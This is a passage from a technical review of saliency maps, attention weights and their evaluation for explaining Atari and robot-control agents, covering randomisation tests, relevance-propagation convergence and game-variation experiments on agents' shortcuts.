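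The maps could also show some of the ways agents used empty space. In Space Invaders, the agent kept its attention on empty spots beside its ship and dodged when a bullet crossed one of them. A list of labelled objects would not have included these spots.

But the weights apply to locations in the grid rather than pixels on the original screen. Before the attention step, the first part of the network combines neighbouring pixels and carries over information from earlier frames. A bright location may therefore contain information about something nearby, or something that has since gone. The recurrent part that chooses the action also has its own memory. As Mott and colleagues acknowledge, the maps don't necessarily show everything the agent uses.

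#### Is attention an explanation?

A dispute over language models in 2019 raised similar doubts. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace studied recurrent networks that did tasks such as judging whether a review was positive. The networks' attention weights generally correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of removing each word. For many texts, they also found a very different set of weights that produced almost the same prediction. They therefore argued that the original weights could not be treated as the reason for the prediction.

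Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a network learns its attention weights together with everything else, so changing them for one text doesn't show that any trained network would use the new ones. They trained whole networks to make the same predictions with different attention weights, and found that this was harder than changing the weights for one text and that the results varied between datasets. They also found that a simpler network, which read each word separately, did better with the original attention weights than with equal ones, so the original weights had captured something about which words were important. On some tasks, though, equal weights had already worked about as well as learned ones, so those tasks could not show much about attention either way.

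Part of the disagreement was about what counts as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention can provide *an* explanation without being the only possible one. That may be enough for a user who wants a plausible account of a prediction. But to predict what a robot will do when an object disappears, an overseer needs to know what the robot's actions depend on, and the reply did not show that attention weights provide this information.

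#### Large weights that matter little

Newer models give clearer examples of misleading attention weights. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer questions about images, which they divide into patches and represent as tokens. Some background tokens received large weights whatever word the model was processing. Performance barely changed when the researchers blocked the text from receiving information from these tokens, but it dropped significantly when they blocked the same number of random image tokens.

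This can happen because, in the attention formula, a token's contribution depends on its value as well as its weight. A token with a weight of 0.6 and a value of size 0.1 contributes 0.06, while a token with a weight of 0.1 and a value of size 2 contributes 0.2. *VisiPruner* (2025) found that the values of these background tokens, known as attention sinks, were unusually small. When the researchers removed the sinks in one example, almost all of their weight moved to similar tokens in the text. The weights have to add up to 1, so a sink may hold weight that has no other use.

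Multiplying each weight by the size of its value is a partial fix, and by that measure Kang and colleagues found that the sinks contributed little. But the weight on a sink can matter even if the sink's content does not. When they moved part of the sinks' weight to the rest of the image throughout the model, the model could no longer produce answers. Moving the weight only in selected parts of the model improved its answers.

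Some tokens with large attention weights do affect the agent's behavior. *RetoVLA* (2025) describes a robot-control model with register tokens, which hold general information about the scene. They don't correspond to any image patch, so a heat map drawn over the image would leave them out. The register tokens received large weights, and replacing them with random noise made the robot fail significantly more often.

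#### Attention in robot-control models

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. Researchers often use attention maps to explain what these models do. *WorldGuide* (2026) reports that background clutter received little attention, "demonstrating the model's strong immunity to visual distractor noise". A direct test of immunity would add or change the clutter and measure what the robot does. *LatBot* (2025) displays the most concentrated map from all the model's layers and attention heads, which makes the model's attention look more focused than it typically is.

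*VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) combines attention maps with experiments on two of these models. Attention fell on regions relevant to the task, but the robots often ignored small changes to the instruction. The researchers also blocked attention between parts of the π0.5 model and measured its success on four sets of tasks. The table gives the results for two of these sets.

| What the researchers blocked in π0.5 | LIBERO-10 | LIBERO-Goal |
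|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.5% | 96.0% |
| Actions attending to the instruction | 39.0% | 96.5% |
| Actions attending to the image | 0% | 4.0% |
| Image and instruction attending to each other | 0% | 11.5% |
| Both routes for the instruction | 71.5% | 10.5% |

On LIBERO-Goal, the model did just as well when its actions could not attend to the instruction, but its success collapsed when the image and the instruction could not attend to each other. The actions probably still used the instruction, through information that had already entered the image tokens. A heat map of attention to the image would show which patches the actions drew on, but not that those patches also carried information from the instruction.

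The LIBERO-10 results show that these experiments also need careful interpretation. Blocking only the exchange between image and instruction caused the collapse to 0%, while blocking both routes for the instruction did much less damage. Missing information alone can't explain this, because blocking both routes should not leave the model with more information. Blocking only the exchange must have disrupted the model in some other way, perhaps by giving the actions unfamiliar instruction tokens.

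Zhang, Xu and colleagues compared attention weights with their random-masking score on π0.5. They changed irrelevant parts of the image, such as the background texture, and measured how closely changes in each map followed changes in the robot's action. The correlations were 0.64 to 0.78 for their score and 0.49 to 0.64 for attention weights. This test favours their score, because they calculate it from changes in the action. Calculating the score takes 5.18 seconds for each decision, compared with 0.079 seconds for running the model once. Faster approximations may not be reliable on every model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found that a gradient-based estimate of the effect of internal changes closely matched the real effect in GR00T N1.7, but not in π0.5.

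### Can gameplay reveal covert attention?

If people use information without looking at it, their actions might reveal what an eye tracker misses. Krauss and Yairi (2025), in *Revealing Covert Attention by Analyzing Human and Reinforcement Learning Agent Gameplay*, tried to recover this information from recordings of Atari games. They trained one network to select a small part of each screen and another to predict the player's next action from that part. They replaced the rest of the screen with features from a random frame and penalised the first network for selecting too much. The selected parts should therefore be useful for predicting the player's actions.

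They applied the method to four people and to trained agents, and compared the resulting maps with predictions of where people look. A score of 1 meant a map matched predicted gaze no better than chance. Across six games, the human maps scored 3.75 on average and the agent maps 3.25, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.065). A map that marked only the centre of the screen scored 2.92. The human maps scored higher than this centre map in five of the six games, but the average difference was not significant either.

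The first version of the study concluded that the method could effectively reveal covert attention. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, the human map marked a nearby ghost that the player was not clearly looking at but might have seen in peripheral vision. A revised version acknowledges that the player may never have attended to some of the marked features, and that the study has no independent measurement to check whether they did.

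Comparing saliency maps with gaze can't show whether an agent uses information that its map leaves out, because almost any result would fit. Agreement seems to support the method, and a difference can be interpreted as covert attention. The network that selects what the map shows first processes the whole screen, so the parts it leaves out can still affect its selection. A feature can also help predict an action even if the player didn't use it.

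The human maps contain useful information about the game. When Krauss and Yairi let new agents see only the parts of the screen these maps selected, about 16% on average, the agents learned about as well as agents that saw everything. Agents that saw the same amount of the screen, selected by predicted gaze, did much worse. This shows that the features selected by the human maps are enough for learning to play, but not that people covertly attend to them.

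Posner's reaction-time experiments suggest a better test. While someone plays, a researcher could briefly flash a target at a place the map marks but the player is not looking at, and another at an unmarked place equally far from the player's gaze. If the maps reveal covert attention, players should detect the target at the marked place faster.

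## Do saliency maps depend on what the network has learned?

A saliency map can leave out information that an agent uses. It can also highlight the ball regardless of what the agent has learned, because the ball is a bright shape on a black screen. An attention statistic computed from such maps would reflect the game's appearance more than what the agent is tracking.

### The randomisation tests

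Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps for image classifiers depend on what the network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and made a new saliency map after each step. Random weights destroy the network's ability to classify, so a map that explains its classifications should change a great deal.

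A second test used a new network trained on images with shuffled labels. This network can memorise the labels of its training images, but it does no better than guessing on new ones. If its saliency maps look the same as those of a network trained on the true labels, the maps can't show how the images relate to their labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, a coarser method based on gradients at the last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed because its maps hardly changed as the researchers randomised more of the network. A later team found a bug in the code that had kept these maps identical even when the early layers changed, but the corrected maps still did not depend on the last layer.

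For integrated gradients, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. After they randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible, and the absolute values of the new maps correlated well with those of the original. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Training had affected which pixels counted for and against the classification, and taking absolute values hid this.

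Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector on the same images. It needs no training and uses no information from the network, yet its output looked very much like some of the saliency maps. A map can therefore look right to a viewer without depending on the network.

### What the replies changed

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) showed that the results of comparing a trained network's maps with a random network's depend on the images. In a photograph of a single bird, most of the strong edges may belong to the bird, so the two networks' maps may agree because there is little else to mark. They made images containing several objects, then trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. On these images, plain gradients and guided backpropagation both marked the object that determined the label, and both gave visibly different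 maps for a random network, so the test gave no reason to prefer either method.

Beylier and colleagues came close to this design with two-ball Pong. They trained some agents in a game where only the first ball brought rewards and others in a game where both did. The agents' attention profiles favoured the first ball when only that ball was rewarded and the second ball when both were. This is good evidence that the profile depends on something the agents learned, although the second ball also moved differently in the two games.

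Binder and colleagues criticised the randomisation procedure in 2023. They argued that randomising from the top down tends to preserve the scale of the activations, so the strongest activations still contribute strongly, according to *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025). They also found that methods which do badly on randomisation tests can do well on tests that remove the marked pixels. In 2024, Hedström and colleagues proposed changing the procedure to average over noisy samples, so that random speckle counts for less, and to replace the similarity score with a measure of how much more complex the map becomes when the whole network is random.

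These replies make it hard to defend using the test to rank saliency methods. But a map that stays the same when the network's choices change completely still can't explain those choices.

### Why positive-only rules lose information

Beylier and colleagues' attention profile uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which Adebayo and colleagues did not include in their randomisation tests. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) did test it in *When Explanations Lie*, and explained mathematically why some versions fail.

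The rule for the image-based agents keeps only positive contributions. For each layer, we can write the shares it hands down as a matrix $Z$, with one column for each neuron above and one row for each neuron below. Passing relevance through several layers means multiplying these matrices:

$$R_{\text{input}} = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n \, R_{\text{output}}$$

Every entry of each matrix $Z_i$ is zero or positive, so each column of the product $Z_1 Z_2$ is a sum of non-negative multiples of the columns of $Z_1$, and its direction lies between theirs. Multiplying by $Z_3$ mixes the columns again and narrows the range of directions further. Eventually all the columns point in nearly the same direction. If they pointed in exactly the same direction, the matrix would have rank one and would turn every input into a multiple of the same vector.

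A small example shows how quickly this can happen:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A^3 = \begin{pmatrix} 14 & 13 \\ 13 & 14 \end{pmatrix}$$

The cosine similarity of the two columns, which is 1 when they point the same way, rises from 0.80 to 0.976 to 0.997. Suppose these matrices carry relevance from two neurons down to two pixels. After one layer, relevance from the first neuron splits 67% to 33% between the pixels, and relevance from the second splits 33% to 67%. After three layers, the splits are 52% to 48% and 48% to 52%, so the map retains almost no information about which neuron mattered.

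Researchers normalise saliency maps before displaying them, so the length of the final vector makes no difference. In a fully converged network, the last layer could change only the map's scale or sign, even though that layer determines the final choice.

The theorem applies to an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices that converges to a limit, provided the limit has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. Fully connected layers meet these conditions. A convolutional layer connects only neighbouring locations, so relevance at opposite ends of the screen takes longer to mix. Sixt and colleagues therefore expect slower convergence across the whole image than in fully connected layers.

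Negative entries can prevent convergence, but they don't always. If we repeatedly multiply the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) by itself, its columns stay at right angles. With rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2), the columns approach exact opposites, so the result is again almost the same vector apart from its sign. Sixt and colleagues found that relevance propagation still converged when it doubled the positive shares and subtracted the negative ones, which is the variant used for Beylier and colleagues' simulated-arm agents. Gradients don't converge in this way, and neither does DeepLIFT, a propagation method that lets positive and negative relevance affect each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too, as their theory predicted.

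They also measured the effect in trained networks. In VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 layers of weights, the positive-only rule gave almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same image. They then measured how similar pairs of random relevance vectors became as the rule passed them back toward the input. Even in a small network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, the median cosine similarity was above 0.999999.

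### Does the result matter in a network of five layers?

Beylier and colleagues' networks for Atari and custom Pong have five layers, counting the output layer. The small network in which relevance converged almost completely has only one more, so the problem isn't confined to very deep networks.

But the figure for the small network doesn't carry over directly. In convolutional layers, Sixt and colleagues calculated the similarity separately at each location. A value near 1 means that how relevance is divided among the channels at a location no longer depends on the layers above, but the amount of relevance at each location still could. An attention profile is built from those amounts.

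To see what full convergence would do to the profile, recall that it multiplies each hidden neuron's relevance by the object's share of that neuron's map. If every neuron had the same map, the ball would have the same share $r$ in all of them:

$$h(\text{ball}) = \sum_k R_k \, r = r \sum_k R_k$$

If every neuron's map gave the ball the same share $r$, the ball's share of the total would also be $r$, whichever neurons the output relied on. In the earlier invented example, the two neurons had different maps, and the ball scored 2.1 against the paddle's 1.8. Swapping the neurons' relevance, so that the first has 3 and the second has 6, lowers the ball's score to 1.5 and raises the paddle's to 2.7, which puts the paddle first. If the two maps had been identical, the swap would have left both scores unchanged.

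A researcher could check for this with almost no extra computation, because calculating the profile already produces a map for each important neuron. If the objects' shares barely vary from neuron to neuron, the profile contains almost no information about the output layer. A fuller test would randomise a trained agent's layers one at a time, from the output down, and recalculate the profile after each step. To judge whether a change is large, the researcher could compare it with the usual difference between agents trained from different random starting points. The researcher could also calculate the profile separately for each action and see whether it changes. Beylier and colleagues do not report a test with randomised weights.

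The weights clearly matter, since profiles computed on a fixed set of frames change during training. But changes in the early layers could cause this even if the later layers had no influence on the profile. For instance, the QR-DQN agents' high score for the bricks in Breakout could reflect how their first layers process the bricks. The profile alone can't show whether the later layers use the bricks to choose actions.

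### Why the maps still look sensible

Positive-only rules produce very clear maps even though they lose so much information. Zheng and colleagues offer an explanation that also covers guided backpropagation, which works differently but produces similar maps.

In a layer with many neurons and random weights, each neuron's weights form a vector in the space of possible images. ReLU zeroes the output of neurons whose vectors point away from the current image, so the remaining vectors all point at least partly towards it. If a method adds these vectors together in positive amounts, the parts perpendicular to the image largely cancel out and the sum points towards the image. An ordinary gradient adds some of them in negative amounts, so it loses this effect.

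Zheng and colleagues prove that such a method approximately reproduces the image in a random network with one large hidden layer, provided the weights are independent and their distribution is the same in every direction. A second theorem, which assumes weight vectors of equal length at right angles, shows how alignment in one layer improves alignment in the layer below. In VGG-16, the maps resembled the image more closely as the researchers applied these rules to more layers. The resemblance was stronger with random weights than with trained ones, because the trained network lost details such as the leaves behind a bird.

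A Pong image is mostly a few bright objects on a plain background, so the theory suggests that a positive-only rule would produce a sharp map of those objects before the agent had learned anything. The profile's first-layer rule does not use pixel values, but most of the relevance that reaches that layer still goes to active neurons, which are likely to be near the objects. A map's sharpness is therefore weak evidence that it correctly describes what the agent uses.

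The image alone can't easily explain why Lapuschkin and colleagues saw relevance on the black pixels of the Breakout tunnel rise during training.

Zheng and colleagues also dispute part of Sixt and colleagues' account. They removed most of the connections in the upper layers of VGG-16, keeping 0.25% of the inputs to a fully connected layer, and the maps changed far more than they did with random weights. They conclude that the maps are not inherently insensitive to the upper layers, and that randomisation happens to preserve the alignment. But removing so many connections may let relevance enter the convolutional layers at only a few places, and Sixt and colleagues had said that these layers mix distant places slowly. Both accounts could be partly right if the upper layers lose control over detail but keep some control over how much relevance each region receives.

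### Shifted inputs and impossibility theorems

Another test changes how an image is encoded without changing the network's output. In 2017, Kindermans and colleagues added a constant to every input and adjusted the first layer to cancel it out. Suppose a network computes $2x$. If we add 1 to every input and apply $2x - 2$ to the shifted inputs, the output stays the same and the gradient is still 2. But a method that multiplies the gradient by the input gives a black pixel a score of 0 before the shift and 2 after it.

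The relevance-based attention profile should pass this test, because its first-layer rule uses only the weights and the later layers receive the same activations as before the shift. Blurring should pass too, since a blurred copy shifts along with the original. Covering part of the screen with black could fail, because the black background no longer has the value zero after the shift.

Saliency methods also disagree about unshifted images. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey argue that each method measures importance relative to its own assumptions, such as what to compare the input with, so the question of which method is correct often has no answer.

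They also cite impossibility theorems that Bilodeau and colleagues published in 2024, and summarise them as proof that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements. The theorems are narrower than that. They apply to methods that are both *complete*, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline output, and *linear*, meaning roughly that the scores for a sum of functions are the sums of the scores for each function. Integrated gradients and Shapley values meet both conditions. If the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks, such scores can do no better than random guessing at some questions about how the model behaves near the input.

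The role of completeness is easy to see with a single input. Compare these two functions at $x = 1$, with a baseline of 0:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$$

Both $f$ and $g$ equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so a complete method must give $x$ a score of 1 in each. But a small increase in $x$ from the input raises $f$ and lowers $g$, a difference that appears in their gradients (1 and −1) but not in their scores.

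Plain gradients are not complete and positive-only relevance propagation is not linear, so these theorems do not apply to either method, but that doesn't mean either one works. Bilodeau and colleagues also found that, when the question is precisely defined, running the model on changed inputs can work better than more complicated methods.

### Removing the marked pixels

Many researchers check a map's faithfulness by deleting the pixels it marks and measuring how much the output changes. But an image with deleted pixels is unlike anything in training, so the network may fail for that reason alone. In 2018, Hooker and colleagues proposed deleting the pixels from the training images too and training a new network on them. If the new network also does badly, the deleted pixels must have contained useful information. Several popular methods did about as well as choosing pixels at random. According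 to Sixt and colleagues, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation both did worse than random, so the test didn't distinguish methods by whether their maps depend on the last layer.

Retraining also tests a different agent from the one we want to explain. Suppose a Pong agent relies on the ball, and we delete the ball and train a new agent. The new agent may learn to use the opponent's paddle instead and score just as well, so its score doesn't show what the first agent used. The deletion can also leak information, since covering the ball with a grey square still shows the new agent where the ball is.

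Deleting pixels without retraining can make the maps seem more accurate than they are for another reason. Zheng and colleagues argue that positive-only rules give high scores to pixels that activate many neurons, so deleting those pixels is likely to disrupt the network's decision. A map could therefore pass this test even if it looked the same for every possible output.

Researchers were still finding faults in these tests in 2026. One popular measure, average drop, is how much confidence the network loses when it sees only the parts of the image that a map marks. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that a map marking the entire image can score extremely well, because nothing is removed. An existing combined score penalises such maps for their complexity, but the paper constructs uninformative maps that score well on both average drop and complexity. *SVD-Fusion CAM*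 (2026) abandons average drop and a related measure, citing a flaw that Zhang and colleagues identified in 2024.

What replaces the deleted pixels can decide the result. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared saliency methods on a network that classifies breast scans. When black pixels replaced the deleted ones, the methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358 (lower is better), and a random ranking scored 0.355. When the network was instead blocked from attending to the deleted patches, the random ranking scored 0.512 and the two best methods scored 0.336. Someone who used only black replacements would have concluded that the maps were nearly worthless. The experiment covers one network, which was right only 57% of the time, but it shows that a poor score can come from the test as well as from the map.

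### A benchmark on Atari agents

Huber, Limmer and André (2022) applied both kinds of test to reinforcement learning in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. They compared five perturbation methods on agents trained to play Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, using 1,000 moments from each game.

Most methods passed the randomisation test. The main exception was the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, whose maps depended little on the output layer. Huber and colleagues tried two changes to find out why. Covering regions with black instead of blurring them made little difference, but measuring the effect on only the chosen action, instead of on all actions together, made the maps depend much more on the output layer. The original formula had measured general changes in the output.

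In the other test, they began with a screen that was entirely black or filled with random values and uncovered 84 pixels at a time, starting with those the map scored highest. With a good map, the agent's estimate of the chosen action's value should recover quickly. These are the average results for Ms. Pac-Man, where higher is better:

| How the saliency method hides a region | Starting from black | Starting from random values |
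|---|---|---|
| Black squares | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Grey squares | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Blurring | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| No method (random map) | 0.53 | 0.85 |

Black squares scored very well in one test and worse than a random map in the other, while grey squares did the reverse. The results varied widely between moments, but the same reversal appeared in Frostbite. Huber and colleagues conclude that each map shows how sensitive the agent is to one type of change, and that researchers should choose a type that is meaningful in the game. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, painting an object black is similar to deleting it.

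An action's estimated value combines how good the current situation is with how the action compares to the alternatives. Huber and colleagues also separated these two parts. If an agent values three actions at 50, 49 and 48, most of each number reflects the situation, and only the differences affect the choice. Subtracting the average isolates those differences, giving 1, 0 and −1. Simple covering did best at finding the pixels that affected the overall values, while SARFA, a method designed to isolate the effect on one action, often did best on the differences. In the Ms. Pac-Man maps the researchers examined, SARFA never marked the displayed score, though the other methods frequently did. The score indicates how well the game is going, but a player doesn't need it to choose a direction.

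### Four methods on the same agents

Beylier and colleagues found a similar disagreement over the score when they compared four saliency methods on custom Pong, with 50 trained agents for each version of the game. Gradients, blurring and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) each put over 60% of their saliency on the background. All three also gave the agent's displayed score more weight than relevance propagation did.

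The researchers suggest that blurry maps cause this, because some of the paddle's saliency may spill onto the score when the agent's paddle is near the top of the screen. Huber and colleagues' results suggest that the network may instead use the score to estimate future reward. The profiles would reflect this because the last hidden layer also feeds that estimate. A researcher could test the two explanations by recalculating the profiles on frames where the paddle is far from the score, or by changing the score and checking whether the estimate changes. If the network does use the score, the blurrier methods correctly mark it as relevant and relevance propagation understates its importance.

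The four methods agreed on many comparisons between agents, but less on how much saliency each object received. All four showed that rewarding the second ball shifted saliency towards it, and that DQN and QR-DQN agents favoured the bricks in Breakout. For A2C and PPO agents, SmoothGrad assigned more saliency to the bricks than the other methods did, perhaps because saliency from the ball or the score had spread into them. In a simulated task where an agent presses coloured buttons, relevance propagation showed significantly more attention to the buttons when the buttons had moved around during training (p = 0.009). Gradients showed a difference in the same direction, but the researchers called that test inconclusive.

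This agreement is no evidence about the output layer, because the gradient, SmoothGrad and blurring profiles are calculated from the last hidden layer. Randomising the output layer would change which actions the agent prefers but leave all three profiles unchanged. Calculating the profiles from the chosen action's score, as Huber and colleagues did to fix the blurring method, would let the output layer affect them.

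## What happened when readings of agents' saliency were tested by experiment?

Randomising a network's weights can show whether a saliency map depends on what the network has learned, but not whether a person has drawn the right conclusion from the map. To check that, researchers usually have to change the game and see whether the agent does what the conclusion predicts.

Researchers have seldom tested their readings of agents' saliency by experiment. Atrey and colleagues examined 90 papers and collected 46 such claims from 11 of them. Only three of the claims came with a further experiment. In one case, researchers had concluded that an agent playing the submarine game Seaquest didn't know it had to surface for air. They watched it play more games and found that it mostly died of suffocation. The other two claims were about agents that seemed to have memorised their moves. When researchers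 put an extra pellet beside a path that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had followed in training, the agent didn't eat it. When researchers inverted the enemies' triangular formation in Space Invaders, the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them.

All three results supported the original claim. This is mildly encouraging, but three is a very small sample, and researchers may be less likely to publish a test that contradicts their own interpretation. Some of the other claims would be hard to test. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues point out that it is unclear what could disprove this.

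"Exploratory Not Explanatory" recommends stating claims based on saliency maps in three parts: which object is salient, what the agent has learned about it, and what behaviour results. The paper tests three such claims on A2C agents using ToyBox, a version of several Atari games in which experimenters can set the game's state directly. Every ToyBox screen comes from the game itself, unlike a blurred image.

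### Tunnels, scores and enemies

In Breakout, saliency often becomes intense around a tunnel through the bricks, and a viewer may conclude that the agent has learned to recognise tunnels and aim at them. If so, a tunnel in a different place should be about as salient. Atrey and colleagues shifted the wall of bricks sideways, which moved the tunnel without changing its shape. Saliency on the tunnel weakened when they shifted the wall left and strengthened when they shifted it right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but this did not restore the original pattern.

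The map is therefore poor evidence that the agent has a general concept of a tunnel. The experiment doesn't rule out that the agent aims at tunnels, because it measured saliency and not where the ball went. For example, the agent might aim well on the side where it usually digs. An experimenter could test this by putting a tunnel in several places and comparing how often the agent sends the ball into it with how often the ball reaches the same spot when the wall is intact.

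The next test used Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the agent's own character, which suggested the agent was using the score to keep its place on a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways over the first 1,000 steps of a game and measured whether changes in the score's saliency correlated with changes in reward. The table gives the correlations for object saliency, which masks one whole object at a time.

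| Change to the displayed score | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to zero every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | below 0.001 |
| Random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | below 0.001 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | 0.20 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls at every step | 0.119 | below 0.001 |

Rewards fell by different amounts, usually because the agent died early, while saliency on the score followed much the same course as in the normal game. Even at the largest correlation, the changes in reward and saliency shared only about 7.5% of their variation. A person could not have told from the saliency alone which changes to the game the agent would cope with.

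The main text describes all but one of these four correlations as insignificant, but in the appendix three of them are significant. This hardly affects the conclusion, because the correlations are weak either way. The p-values also look too small, because they match a sample of about 1,000 independent steps, when each step of a game is very similar to the next. Some of the correlation may also come from how it was calculated. When an agent died early, the researchers carried its last reward forward and set its saliency to zero, so both would tend to be lower than in the normal game.

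The experiment also supports the maps in one respect. Changing the displayed score changed how the agent played, so the policy does use the score, which is the second of the four claims set out at the start. The maps don't show how the policy uses it, but the agent's behaviour gives a little evidence. Atrey and colleagues single out resets and random numbers, which break the score's normal order, as the changes that made the agent play worse. If the agent were using the exact score to look up its next move, freezing the score should have been just as damaging.

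Atrey and colleagues' last test concerned Amidar's enemies, which seemed more salient when they were close to the agent. A viewer might conclude that the agent notices nearby enemies in order to avoid them. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the correlations between distance and object saliency for the five enemies ranged from −0.298 to 0.119, with no consistent direction. When the researchers then moved salient enemies closer or farther away, the correlations were all close to zero.

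With the blurring method, all five enemies were more salient in ordinary play when they were closer, although the paper summarizes the result as "no correlation". The correlations were weak but statistically significant, between −0.19 and −0.32. When the experimenters moved the enemies, the relationship was significant for only one of the five. Viewers may therefore have noticed a real pattern but misjudged its cause. For example, enemies might tend to be close in certain parts of the maze, and the saliency might depend on the place.

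The experiment did not measure whether the agent avoided enemies, so it can't show whether the agent uses their positions. Distance may also be the wrong quantity to compare with saliency. Atrey and colleagues added the horizontal and vertical distances between the agent and the enemy, but in a maze, an enemy two steps away along a passage is more dangerous than one at the same distance in an unconnected passage. If the agent responded to danger, saliency might therefore have little relationship to distance.

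### Pong with a hidden opponent

A different kind of agent revealed the Pong agents' reliance on the opponent's paddle. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* introduces agents that receive a list of objects and relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects, and choose actions with a decision tree. A person can follow the tree to see which quantities led to a move. In Pong, the tree used the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

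To find out why this worked, the researchers recorded the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball during 100,000 frames of random play. The two heights had a correlation of 99.6%. Kendall's coefficient was 96.4%, which means roughly that if the ball was higher at one moment than at another, the paddle was also higher about 98% of the time. Because the ball flickers on the screen, the researchers suggest that the paddle may be a more reliable guide than the ball itself.

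This led them to test the ordinary agents that learn from pixels, whose saliency maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles. When the opponent was hidden but still playing, these agents' scores fell to the level of random play.

The researchers take the collapse as a reason to doubt the maps' faithfulness. If the agents don't use the ball's position, the maps should not have marked the ball.

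The other interpretation is that the maps correctly marked the opponent's paddle, but people misjudged what the agents use it for. Blüml and colleagues lean towards this view, writing that such maps can identify the parts of the screen that determine an action without explaining the reasoning behind it.

The collapse supports this view of the paddle, but hiding the opponent can't show whether the agents also use the ball. To test that, an experimenter could hide or move the ball while keeping the opponent visible and in place. If the agents' actions didn't change, the saliency on the ball would be misleading.

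An attention statistic would not have prevented the misreading. Suppose 30% of an agent's saliency fell on the opponent's paddle. The agent might be using the paddle to aim or to find the ball, and the percentage could be the same either way. More frames of normal play would barely help, because the paddle and the ball are almost always at the same height.

The researchers also removed the opponent from the inputs of their decision-tree agents and retrained them. These agents played well whether or not the opponent was visible, so the game is playable with the opponent hidden. But their inputs were the same in both versions of the game, so this result can't show how much hiding the opponent disrupts a network that sees the whole screen.

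A variation called the lazy opponent deals with this better. The opponent's paddle stays visible but stops moving while the ball travels towards the agent. Blüml and colleagues tested six kinds of agent on this version. On Pong's scale of −21 to 21, the DQN agents' score fell from 19 to −15 and the PPO agents' from 18 to −15. Because both paddles are on the screen, a missing object can't explain the drop. The ball and paddle do appear in unfamiliar combinations, but any experiment that separates two such closely linked cues has to create them.

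This is good evidence that most of these agents use the opponent's paddle to decide where to move. A fall in the score can't show whether they also use the paddle to track the ball.

IMPALA agents scored 9 in the normal game and 6 against the lazy opponent, a difference small enough to be chance. If attention statistics show which agents depend on the opponent's paddle, the paddle's share of attention should be clearly smaller in IMPALA agents than in DQN or PPO agents. To test this, a researcher would need to make the prediction before looking at the scores.

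### Do simplified games reveal what agents rely on?

The lazy opponent is one of more than 224 variations that Blüml and colleagues created for 33 Atari games by changing values in the game's memory. Most make the game easier or change only its appearance. Researchers had already shown that agents do badly when a game becomes harder. That was weak evidence that the agents had learned the wrong thing, because people do badly too. If an agent fails at an easier version of the game, its original skill probably depended on something a person would consider irrelevant.

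About 130 people took part in a comparison with trained agents on 15 games. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes, and then played a variation for 15 minutes. Their average scores rose on 13 of the variations and fell on the other two. The agents mostly did much worse. Even IMPALA, which handled the variations best among the agents that learn from pixels, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games.

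The comparison somewhat favours the human players. They always played the variation last, after more practice, and could keep learning during it, whereas the agents' networks were fixed. But these advantages can't explain why so many agents' scores collapsed. When Blüml and colleagues stopped all the cars in the road-crossing game Freeway, for instance, the DQN agents' score fell from 27 to 0.

Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents rely on shortcuts. That is plausible, but a lower score shows only that the policy depended on something the variation changed. An agent that had learned to time its crossings by watching the traffic might fail when the traffic stops, even though it was right to watch the traffic. The results also varied with the type of agent and how the cars were stopped, which makes it hard to name a single shortcut that explains them all. When all the cars stopped,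 PPO agents' scores fell from 31 to about 8, while IMPALA agents' scores rose from 33 to 35. In a variation that stopped the cars at the edge, PPO agents' scores rose to 39 and IMPALA agents' scores fell to 11.

The same study included agents that receive descriptions of the objects instead of the full picture. Colour changes hardly affected them, but they still did much worse on most variations that changed how the game works. Attention profiles describe an agent in terms of objects, so even a perfect list of the objects an agent uses may not be enough to predict what it will do when those objects behave differently.

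The table compares three of the variations. Each figure is the average of the middle half of the scores, and the arrow shows the change from the normal game.

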